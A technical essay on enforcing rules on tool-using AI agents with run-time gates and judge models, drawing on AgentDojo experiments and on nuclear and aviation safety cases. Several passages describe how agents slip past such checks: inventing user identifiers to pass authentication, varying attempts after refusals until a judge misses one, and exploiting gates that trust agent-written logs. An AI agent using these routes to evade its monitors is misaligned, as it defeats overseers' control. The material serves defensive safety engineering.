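RA[*T*; Π] describes what the gate can recognise using a state machine with a fixed number of memory slots for data, plus counters. *T* is the set of tests the machine can apply to data and counters, such as "same recipient as before" or "total at most 500 euros". Π is a fixed list of predicates (true-or-false facts) supplied from outside the machine, such as "this version has passed review". A gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which prefixes are still acceptable.

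The first half of the proof assumes that both conditions hold. The gate then works like a gate with an approved set, with Good(*P*) in place of the prefixes of approved sequences.

For the other half, suppose that *P* is not a safety property. Then some forbidden run *x* has no bad prefix, so the agent could still turn each of its prefixes into a permitted run. When the agent proposes the first action of *x*, the gate has to allow it, because a permitted run starts the same way and the gate may not interfere with permitted runs. The same reasoning applies to every later action, so the gate allows all of *x*, although the rule forbids it. A gate that decides partly at random has the same limit, and so does one that can replace one action with another.

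The theorem assumes that the predicates in Π are true. If the release log contained a false entry, unreviewed code could go live and the theorem would still hold. Dantas and colleagues describe such a failure on a customer service benchmark, where models got past authentication checks by inventing user identifiers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in rules such as "an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object". More precise rules depend on more of the run's recorded content, some of which an attacker may be able to write.

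### Which rules software can analyse

Before a gate goes into use, a reviewer may want software to check its rules, for example to find out whether any sequence of actions can reach a given bad state. If no sequence can reach a state that the gate is supposed to block, the rule for that state never refuses anything and probably contains a mistake. Whether software can always answer this question depends on the language the developer uses to write the rules.

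Ray shows that the question is undecidable for a language with two counters that can go up and down and that the rules can test for zero, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every set of rules. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a general method would also determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible. A rule language for a warehouse agent could have this problem if it tracks stock in two places and branches when either is empty. No general method can analyze such rules in advance, but the gate can still enforce them because it only has to update the counters and check the result at each step.

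Ray also identifies a more restricted language in which software can always answer. Its counters only go up, and the rules compare each counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. The rules can also check whether two pieces of data are the same. This is enough for many ordinary requirements:

- authenticate a user before giving access;
- pay each recipient no more than a fixed amount per day;
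- send nothing after the user has withdrawn permission.

For a daily cap of 500 euros per recipient, the analysis needs only 502 values for the proposed total: 0 to 500 and "more than 500", because the exact amount no longer matters once the total passes 500. Recipients don't affect one another, so the software can check whether any of them can exceed the cap by examining just one. The daily limit requires a trusted clock to attach the date to each payment. This language excludes counters that decrease, so it can't express a cap on a total that refunds can reduce.

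The problem for the restricted language is in PSPACE, so the memory needed to solve it grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, but the time can still grow exponentially. Dantas and colleagues report that methods that explore a system's possible states run into this exponential growth at realistic task sizes, so a small approved set remains easier to check even when the language allows analysis.

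### Predicates that a model judges

The exact guarantee suits facts that ordinary software can establish. In Ray's example, an assistant sends emails and makes payments. Software can add up the payments and check whether the user has withdrawn permission. It is harder for software to tell whether an email contains personal information, so a developer may ask a language model to judge that.

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes criteria for deciding which rules to enforce at run time. The best candidates have clear conditions that software can observe before the action, require little judgement, and prevent harm that would be hard to undo. For a purchasing agent, Koch rates "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" as highly enforceable. He gives "supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" a low rating and leaves it to system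 design, audits and human review. These ratings are one author's proposal, and he has not tested them on deployed agents.

A judge model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. The judge can miss a violation or flag a harmless action. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless actions. Ray uses a standard statistical result to show that the information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can be.

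Additional information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that saw only the action would have to guess. When also told the source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored both cases equally in the other 108.

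Small error rates also add up over a long run. Let *b* be the probability that the judge misses a violation, and suppose that the agent attempts a violation in each of *H* steps. If the misses are independent, the judge catches all *H* violations with probability (1 − *b*)^*H*. The probability of at least one miss is therefore

1 − (1 − *b*)^*H*.

With *b* = 0.01 and *H* = 50, this probability is about 39%, so a judge that catches 99% of violations would let at least one through in roughly two runs out of five. Reducing that to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%.

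Most agents don't attempt a violation at every step. If each step is a violation with independent probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *qb*)^*H*, and with *q* = 0.1 the result falls to about 5%. The judge's errors also may not be independent across steps. Repeating an action that the judge reliably catches adds no risk, but an agent that varies its attempts after each refusal may find one the judge misses sooner than the formula suggests.

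### A calibrated guarantee

A developer can keep the risk below a target by setting the threshold with conformal risk control, the method Ray uses. The developer collects *n* examples of violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold low enough that the expected miss rate on a new violation is at most δ/*H*, where δ is the acceptable probability of an unsafe run and *H* is the maximum number of steps. Each step then contributes at most δ/*H* to the risk, so the total is at most δ. The calculation does not require misses to be independent or scores to follow a particular distribution.

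In Ray's procedure, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score among the *n* example violations, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ/*H* rounded down. If *k* is zero, the gate refuses everything. With δ = 5% and *H* = 50, the developer needs at least 999 example violations before the gate can allow any action. Calibrating on whole runs instead removes the division by *H* but requires a collection of representative runs.

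The guarantee requires the violations in the calibration set and those in deployment to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new model or set of tools can break this condition. An attacker can also break it, because the wording of the material a judge reads can shift its verdict. Calibration on ordinary violations then no longer supports the stated risk, unless the developer has bounded how much wording can raise the miss rate and tightened the threshold to match.

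Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and runs, so the risk at the particular threshold a developer has obtained may still exceed δ. The exact guarantee covers every run, whatever the agent proposes, as long as the predicates are true. A safety case that relies on both guarantees should state them as separate claims. For the release agent, the developer could claim that no version goes live without a log entry, and separately estimate how often a model accepts a worthless review as genuine.

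Ray tried the calibration on 23 judges with 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were violations. With a target miss rate of 5%, the procedure made every gate refuse everything, because it calibrated on only half of the violations, which was too few. With a target of 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but refused 78% of harmless instructions. The judges saw only short instructions without the surrounding run, so these figures are weak evidence of a deployed gate's error rates.

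### Tests with the agent and gate together

A refusal can change what the agent does next, so a judge's error rates on recorded actions don't determine how the whole system will perform. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that behave identically without a gate. After a refusal, one ends the run safely and the other may attempt a new violation. A developer can't tell which system they have from recordings of runs without a gate.

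Ray therefore also ran a small agent on AgentDojo with the gate in place, for 949 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | none | 25.4% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but it did so by blocking most calls, and the agent completed fewer of its tasks. The gate with the larger judge interfered much less, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant across the groups of tasks. The agent failed about three quarters of its tasks even without a gate, so the effect on a more capable agent's task completion could be quite different.

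In a separate test, Ray ran the same 389 cases with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. So some attacks succeeded only after the gate changed the course of the run. A developer who only replayed old recordings through the judge would have missed them.

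## Protection systems in nuclear safety cases

Nuclear engineers, like the developer of a gate, have to connect what a device does to the harm it avoids. They do this for reactor protection systems, which override normal operation when something goes wrong. Welbourne describes these systems in *Safety critical software in process control and nuclear power*. The system compares plant signals, such as coolant temperature, with thresholds. Three or four channels do this in parallel and vote, so a single faulty channel need not decide the outcome. If enough channels agree, the system "trips" the reactor by dropping control rods that stop the chain reaction. It also starts pumps and operates valves to limit the effects of the fault.

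In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires almost every nuclear installation to have a licence, and the regulator can attach conditions to it. Several of these conditions together create the need for a safety case, as Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) explain in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for the government's Health and Safety Commission. No single law defines the term, but the Commission described a safety case as "a living dossier" behind every safety-related decision the licensee makes. The licensee writes the case and has primary responsibility for safety, while the regulator assesses whether the case is acceptable.

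### From initiating fault to evidence

The part of the case that justifies a protection system follows a chain:

1. **Initiating faults.** The licensee lists all known events that could start an accident, including equipment failures, external hazards and staff errors. The plant needs protection against every fault expected more often than once in 100,000 years. The licensee also analyses rarer faults, to plan how staff would manage an accident.
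2. **Safety function.** For each fault, engineers work out what has to happen to prevent harm. If the plant loses its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, the reactor must shut down and something else must remove the heat.
3. **Required reliability.** The engineers calculate how dependable the protection has to be.
4. **Design.** They choose equipment that can plausibly reach that figure.
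5. **Evidence.** They show, through analysis and testing, that the equipment does reach it.

The third step uses the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the probability that the system fails to act when a fault requires it to. This measure suits equipment that rarely has to act. For a control system that works continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour or year instead.

Welbourne gives the calculation in round figures. Many national regulators want the total frequency of radioactive releases to be below about one per million years. A frequent fault such as loss of feedwater can happen up to ten times a year. If a fault occurs *f* times a year and the protection has a pfd of *p*, the protection fails *f* × *p* times a year. With *f* = 10, keeping that below 10⁻⁶ requires a pfd of 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. A fault expected once in a thousand years would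 need a pfd of only 10⁻³.

The developer of the release agent could do the same calculation. If the agent tries to route traffic to unreviewed code ten times a year, and the developer will accept one such release per century, the gate needs a pfd of 10⁻³. But the attempt rate depends on the model and could change with the next update, whereas a plant's operators have a much steadier record of how often pumps fail.

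### Operating limits and interlocks

A nuclear licence also requires operating rules, which draw on the safety case and set limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure and power. An interlock is a device that blocks an action until some condition holds, for instance by keeping the door to a treatment room locked while a radiation source is exposed. Together, these limits and interlocks are the nearest nuclear counterpart of an approved set. The limits define the conditions the plant may operate in, and interlocks stop people or machines from taking steps in a dangerous order. The licensee has to show that operation anywhere within the limits is acceptable, just as the agent's developer has to show that every approved sequence is acceptable.

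The comparison fails because a reactor has few relevant states and engineers understand the physics that connects them. According to Welbourne, about 80 conventional logic diagrams can represent the input and actuation logic for protecting a pressurised water reactor. Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers know the full range of demands on a reactor protection system and how often each occurs. An agent has far too many possible sequences to list, and the effect of each may depend on what a file contains or how a customer reacts. The developer also has no physical law for determining which sequences are alike.

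A protection system also has a safe state to bring the plant to. A tripped reactor still needs cooling, but engineers have planned for that condition in detail. A gate that blocks an agent's action can leave a payment half finished, and the agent, unlike a broken pump, may then try another way to complete the task.

Even in conventional engineering, people misjudge which states are possible. Littlewood and colleagues report that many "software failures" happened because the software reached a state its designers had not planned for. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4 and failed after it met different conditions during launch. A developer who gives an agent a new tool but keeps the old approved set could make a similar mistake.

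### The regulator's two-part demand

Engineers can often estimate the reliability of a valve from records of similar valves. This doesn't work well for software, because it fails through design faults present in every copy. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator, therefore expects two kinds of evidence about a computer-based safety system. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, calls them production excellence and independent confidence-building. The table applies them to the release agent's gate.

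| Part of the demand | What ONR expects | A counterpart for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Production excellence | recognised standards, quality management, and tests of every function, with validation by people who did not design the system | a written specification, controlled changes to the code, and tests of every arrow in the state machine |
| Independent confidence-building | a searching examination of the finished product by a team independent of the supplier, preferably with different methods | an outside team that analyses the deployed code and attacks the running gate |

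Strength in one part can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the licensee finds weaknesses in how the supplier produced the system, it has to compensate with measures aimed at those weaknesses. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the licensee must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

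The guide also limits the reliability a licensee can claim. Without a robust justification, the claimed probability of failure per demand for a computer-based system should be no lower than about 0.3. With the full two-part demonstration, the lowest probability ONR considers justifiable for a single system is 10⁻⁴.

ONR is wary of licensees who combine several weak systems to claim a large reduction in risk. Three systems with a pfd of 0.3 each would have a joint pfd of 0.027 if they failed independently. For low-integrity systems that support safety, ONR's guide generally limits the combined claim to about 0.1, because software faults may affect several systems at once. The same caution applies to a developer who stacks a prompt filter, a judge model and an output filter and multiplies their error rates.

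ONR has applied the two-part demand to recent designs. It reported significant shortfalls in production excellence when it assessed the platform that would run the main protection software in the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. The company proposing the reactor had to plan work to address them. ONR (2024) describes the protection system for the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C as large and complex, and says that testing plays a significant role in its justification.

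### The Sizewell B primary protection system

The regulator made an early form of the two-part demand at Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor. The plant has two protection systems, each with four channels. Hansard's *Sizewell B* (1990) records that a minister told Parliament the regulator wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing for the computer-based system. It also records that the regulator would not allow the operator to load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system.

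Littlewood and colleagues give the reliability the safety case needed from each system, and Hansard (1989) describes the faults each system was designed to cover.

| System | Technology | Faults covered | Required pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | computers | all faults | 10⁻³ |
| Secondary | hard-wired, without computers | the more likely faults | 10⁻⁴ |

The 10⁻³ figure covers only failures to trip the reactor and keep it safe afterwards. Needless trips have a separate limit because they also affect safety, though less seriously. The same distinction applies to a gate's misses and its needless refusals.

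The primary system was more sophisticated but had the easier target, 10⁻³. In 1991 the regulator judged that software could support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ if it met every part of a demanding special procedure, but that 10⁻⁵ was impracticable to demonstrate with the methods of the time. The 10⁻³ target therefore left a margin for doubt about the software.

Welbourne lists the work that supported the claim. Engineers reviewed the documents and code, and traced each requirement through to its implementation. They also compared the code running on the target machines with the source code, in case the translation had introduced errors. Static analysis examined the code without running it (Ward, 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*). For dynamic testing, engineers fed simulated plant signals to representative equipment through a test harness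 built by Rolls-Royce and Associates (Tooley and Stokes, 1992, *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*).

The whole effort took about 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or 400 lines per person-year. The purchaser, Nuclear Electric, put about as much work into its independent assessment as the supplier did into development. Needing this much work is a strong reason to keep a gate small. A gate that enforces the release agent's five-state machine might need a few hundred lines, although the database and operating system beneath it would add many more.

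Some specialists were still unhappy with the size of the program. The Independent quotes Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, who accepted that Nuclear Electric had done a good job but called reliance on 100,000 lines of code "unsatisfactory". His group's letter also pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification.

The assessors also disagreed with other experts about testing. The assessors and the regulator agreed that the evidence supported a pfd of 10⁻³. The other experts wanted more confidence in that figure. They asked for further tests that reproduced the mix of demands expected in real operation, so that they could calculate the pfd statistically. At five minutes per test, the roughly 4,600 failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence would take 16 days of continuous running. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective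 principle that could settle whether the extra confidence was necessary. Reviewers of an agent's safety case will face the same question, with fewer precedents to guide them.

### A second system of a different kind

The primary system alone could not protect against frequent faults. With a pfd of 10⁻³ and ten losses of feedwater a year, it would fail to respond to one about once a century. If the two systems failed independently, their joint pfd would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, the figure in Welbourne's calculation. For a fault expected once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone would reduce the frequency of unprotected faults to once in ten million years, so the secondary system could leave out the rarest faults.

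Adding more channels to the primary system would not have achieved this. Its four channels ran identical copies of the software, so any error in the software was present in all of them. Extra channels protect against a broken component, but a shared design fault can defeat every channel at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

Two different systems can also fail together. If the secondary system failed in one of every hundred cases where the primary had failed, the joint pfd would be 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. Earthquakes, fires and loss of shared cooling can disable unrelated equipment, and two teams of programmers may misunderstand the same requirement. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that a second, different software system improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. They see a better case for a very simple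 backup, possibly a hard-wired one, because engineers can be more confident that it is free of some kinds of design fault.

Other countries accepted two computer systems. Welbourne reports that a French reactor series combined a system claimed at about 10⁻⁴ with a supporting one at about 10⁻², and that the two were treated as independent. The Darlington plant in Canada had two computer-based shutdown systems at about 10⁻⁴ each. The Canadian regulator questioned the quality of the evidence when their development was well advanced. The extra work included rewriting the requirements in formal logic and demonstrating about 10,000 successful trips.

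British practice still favours a backup without computers. In its 2023 guide, ONR says that when the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them uses computers, another should not. ONR also treated a hard-wired protection system as a sign of current good practice when it assessed the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor. For an AI agent, adding a second judge model from the same family would be like adding a second channel with the same software, because both models may be misled by the same email. A backup that works differently could be a rule in the website's traffic router that accepts only versions signed by the review system.

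### Changes after approval

The evidence for a protection system applies to a particular version of it. At Darlington, according to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers could not change the software after commissioning because nobody could feasibly show that it would remain as reliable, and this created serious costs over the life of the plant. Developers of AI agents change models, tools and prompts far more often than nuclear engineers change protection software, so they have to design the gate and its safety case to allow for updates.

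The surrounding safety case also needs regular review. ONR (2025) assessed the third periodic safety review of Sizewell B and found 12 of its 15 assessments satisfactory, including all the engineering ones. But although the review covered a single well-studied reactor, ONR found that the experienced operator had not reviewed the existing safety case as thoroughly as good practice requires and had missed some aspects altogether.

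### Defence in depth and the duty to reduce risk

Protection systems are one layer of defence in depth, which places several successive barriers between a fault and harm to the public. The nuclear industry usually counts five levels. The first prevents abnormal operation, and the second corrects it. The third controls the accidents that the plant's designers planned for, the fourth limits severe accidents, and the fifth reduces off-site harm from any radioactive release. A trip system belongs mainly to the third level.

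For the release agent, the first two levels might be a model that normally follows the procedure and software that prompts it when it misses a step. The gate would be the third level, an automatic rollback if customers start to see errors would be the fourth, and a process for refunding anyone charged twice would be the fifth. The developer could see from the gate's refusals how often the earlier levels fail. A rising number of refusals would be a warning even if the gate stopped every attempt.

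British law also requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk reduced this far "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Above one level, risk is intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. Below a much lower level, it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the licensee must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so a licensee that meets a numerical target must still consider further safeguards. If the release agent's gate met its target and adding the signature check to the traffic router would take a day, a developer following this principle would probably still have to add the check.

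ALARP is difficult to apply to software because people can estimate the cost of a further review but not how much it would reduce the risk. Littlewood and colleagues explain that regulators then fall back on accepted good practice and engineering judgement. For AI agents, regulators have much less accepted practice to draw on.

### Artificial intelligence in nuclear safety cases

In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because the networks' behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. The concern remains. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, says that AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour. This makes their hazards hard to analyse and limits what testing can establish.

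Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component, and its study includes an architecture in which monitors limit what the AI can do. Adelard mostly assumes that the model stops learning before deployment. If the model kept learning, the licensee would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard also expects commercial products to contain more code written by language models, so the developer of a gate may need to ask who or what wrote its components. The study advises the regulator and sets no binding requirements. Adelard describes regulation in this area as still emerging, although ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications in 2024.

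Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, tried to write a safety case for a robotic glovebox. A glovebox is a sealed container with built-in gloves for handling hazardous material. In this version, two robot arms would identify, cut, clean and package radioactive samples. The hardware and the image-recognition methods exist, but the decision-making AI is hypothetical. The team used SACE, a University of York method that adds an analysis of the machine's decisions to conventional safety work.

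At each decision point, the engineers listed the machine's options and compared the real situation with the machine's internal record of it. Hazards arise where the two differ. For instance, the arm might grasp a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and spread contamination inside the box. The engineers therefore required the arm to ensure it has the correct tool before grasping. An interlock could enforce that rule with a simple sensor. They also required the arm to keep clear of its own mounting frame while moving. Meeting that requirement may depend on machine vision, so a check based on the same cameras could make the same mistake as the AI.

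The glovebox is a favourable case because its operators control the pressure, humidity and lighting inside it. The full range of tasks was still too large to analyse, so the team narrowed the work to four uses. SACE contains no guidance on how to check that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, and they relied on peer review to judge completeness. The safety case was about 40% finished when they published, so it illustrates how such an argument might begin but isn't evidence that a regulator would accept one.

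Mulvana and colleagues also found that fixed, pre-defined automation could easily replace many of the autonomous functions. They recommend that anyone proposing autonomy justify the need for it, and they expect the additional safety case to roughly double safety assurance time at first. A tightly gated agent may not need autonomy either. If the release agent's approved set lets it decide only which version to release, an ordinary script could do most of its work and would be easier to justify.

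## Run-time monitors in aviation assurance

An aircraft has to keep flying after a fault is detected, whereas a reactor can shut down, so a device that overrides an aircraft's controls must hand control to something that can fly it. Aviation engineers have therefore had to work out what a monitor needs besides a correct rule.

### Severity and permitted probability

Civil aircraft regulators require failures with worse effects to be less likely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) gives manufacturers of large aircraft an accepted way to show that they meet this requirement.

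| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience to passengers | no limit |
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins or higher workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
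| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a given type. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit for each failure condition comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only 10⁻⁹ per hour.

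Even when a design meets the numerical target, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, apart from narrow exceptions. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

The FAA also limits latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. One accepted limit is that the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can go unnoticed must not exceed 1/1000. A gate can fail this way if it starts executing every action while the agent is behaving well. If a fault disables the gate once in 10,000 hours on average, testing the gate with a harmless forbidden action every ten hours would just meet the limit, since 10/10,000 = 1/1000.

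These calculations cover events such as bird strikes and icing, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. An attacker who keeps looking for a way past a gate is more like a saboteur than a natural hazard, so past failure rates may be of little use in predicting how often the attacker will succeed.

The severity classes also depend on assumptions about how people will respond. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died in the crashes. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the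 2024 circular implements that instruction. A developer who classifies a wrong payment as "minor" because a clerk will notice and reverse it makes a similar assumption.

### Assurance levels and standards

Failure records provide little information about design faults in software, so manufacturers control those faults through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. This work must be more rigorous when the possible effects of a fault are more severe.

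The aviation industry standard ARP4761 describes methods of safety analysis, such as fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A second standard, ARP4754, uses the results to assign each function a level, from A for catastrophic effects to E for none. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to go wrong, ARP4754 allows the manufacturer to develop one at level A and the other as low as level C, or both at level B. This gives manufacturers a reason to use monitors, because a rigorously developed monitor can reduce the work required on the complicated function it watches.

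Civil certification relies mainly on compliance with such standards. The manufacturer shows that it has met each objective, but the argument that an aircraft meeting these objectives is safe stays largely implicit. UK military aviation and air traffic services instead use safety cases, which must state that argument explicitly. The developer of an agent's gate has no comparable standards to comply with, so an explicit argument is the more realistic model.

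### Structural coverage

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. It requires developers to derive tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

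Suppose the release agent's gate routes traffic to a version only when *A* ∧ (*B* ∨ *C*) is true, where

- *A* means that the version has a review on record;
- *B* means that the scheduled release window is open;
- *C* means that an engineer has declared an emergency.

Four tests achieve MC/DC for this decision:

| Test | *A*: reviewed | *B*: window open | *C*: emergency | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
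| 1 | true | true | false | execute |
| 2 | false | true | false | refuse |
| 3 | true | false | false | refuse |
| 4 | true | false | true | execute |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *A*, tests 1 and 3 only in *B*, and tests 3 and 4 only in *C*. The result changes within each pair, so each condition has affected the outcome on its own. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests to show this, while testing every combination takes 2^*n*, or eight in this case.

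If the programmer had forgotten the emergency exception, the gate would wrongly refuse in test 4. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the level B requirement for this decision but would miss the mistake.

But suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote (*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ *C*. All four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. In an emergency, this gate would send the public to an unreviewed version. Testing all eight combinations would reveal the mistake and is easy for a decision this small.

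Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. When some code remains unexercised, engineers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code has no purpose. Coverage doesn't show that the requirements are complete. If nobody required the reviewer to be someone other than the author, the gate contains no code for that check, and coverage can still reach 100%. Structural coverage also doesn't measure how many of the relevant tasks and hazards an approved set addresses, which is a different sense of "coverage".

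### Run-time assurance

Structural coverage is of little use for a neural network. A few tests can execute every line of the program that runs the network, but the network's behaviour depends on learned weights that cannot be traced to requirements. Run-time assurance leaves such functions in control only while a simpler component confirms that the aircraft is safe.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published for unmanned aircraft in 2017, uses a similar design. It works like this:

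1. An untrusted function, such as a learned autopilot, issues a command.
2. A trusted monitor checks whether the aircraft will stay within safe limits.
3. If it will, a switch passes the command to the controls.
4. If it won't, the switch hands control to a trusted fallback, such as a basic autopilot that turns the aircraft around or lands it.

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. It has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the proven control laws of the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one could take over.

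Run-time assurance works only if the monitor acts early enough. A drone flying at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross might need 60 metres to turn. If the monitor checks the drone's position once a second and switching to the fallback takes half a second, the monitor must be set to trigger the switch at least 20 × 1.5 + 60 = 90 metres before the boundary. Wind and position errors would increase that distance. Timing is easier for a gate because it checks each action before the action takes effect. But if an earlier approved action started something that continues without the agent, such as a scheduled deletion, refusing the agent's next action won't stop it.

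The fallback must also be safe from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. If a drone's fallback is to return to base, the monitor must switch while the drone still has enough battery to get there. A gate's usual fallback is to refuse the action. When the release agent has selected a version but not yet sent it traffic, refusal is safe because users stay on the old version. Once a faulty version is live, refusing further actions leaves it in public use. The safe response is then to roll back, which works only if the old version is still available. A gate that followed the 777's principle would refuse to route traffic to version 4.2 unless version 4.1 was ready to take it back.

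Finally, the untrusted function and its safeguards must not fail together. If the learned autopilot and the monitor use the same faulty position sensor, both may wrongly locate the drone inside the boundary. The release agent has the same problem if the gate relies on log entries that the agent writes. The gate could instead get the result from a review system that the agent can't write to.

### Guarding AI with simpler systems

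Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make a general case for run-time monitoring of AI. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust AI components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems, some of which they can assure by conventional means. The paper contrasts this with a trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek assurance from the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and expect real systems to fall between them.

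Bloomfield and Rushby start from the limits of testing. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft manufacturers avoid this by examining the design as well. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of another 10*n*. Engineers don't understand the inside of a neural network well enough to gain this initial confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby want other components to check the network's behaviour during operation.

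The value of a run-time monitor depends on where it gets its information. An ordinary navigation system can determine whether an unmanned aircraft is inside its permitted airspace, so engineers can assure the entire monitor without trusting any AI. A self-driving car is harder to monitor because the monitor may itself need AI to detect pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle" and never established her path. A monitor that relied on the same information would also have lacked her path, even if its rules were perfect.

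Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures. Four of them have close counterparts for the release agent:

| Architecture | Can engineers assure it? | Counterpart for the release agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | no | a model with instructions to obtain a review |
| AI with a guard that uses the AI's own picture of the world | no, even if the guard's rules are correct | a gate that relies on log entries written by the agent |
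| AI with a conventional backup guard that has its own information | yes, but it may intervene crudely | a traffic router that accepts only versions signed by the review system |
| AI with both guards | yes, and the backup should intervene less often | the gate and the router together |

The weaker guard is useful in the last design because the backup's interventions are disruptive. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The backup detects an unidentified obstacle and brakes hard. A safety system between the two could have changed lanes earlier. Because the backup guarantees safety, this middle system can be less reliable. The safety case needs it only to support the claim that emergency braking will be rare enough to tolerate. Similarly, a judge model could send an agent's poor plan back for revision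 before the gate has to refuse an action halfway through the task.

Bloomfield and Rushby share ONR's caution about multiplying the failure probabilities of different systems, because engineers have no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent. In earlier research, Bev Littlewood and Rushby worked out a better-founded calculation for a guard so simple that it may contain no relevant faults. If the agent attempts a forbidden action in a proportion *p* of runs, and *q* is the probability that the gate contains a fault that could let one through, then the probability of a forbidden action getting through in a run is at most *p* × *q*, even if a faulty gate fails every time. With both at 1%, that is one in 10,000. Multiplication is more defensible here because the gate either has such a fault or doesn't, however difficult a particular run may be. But the developer still has to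 justify both numbers, and a new model or a determined attacker could raise *p*.

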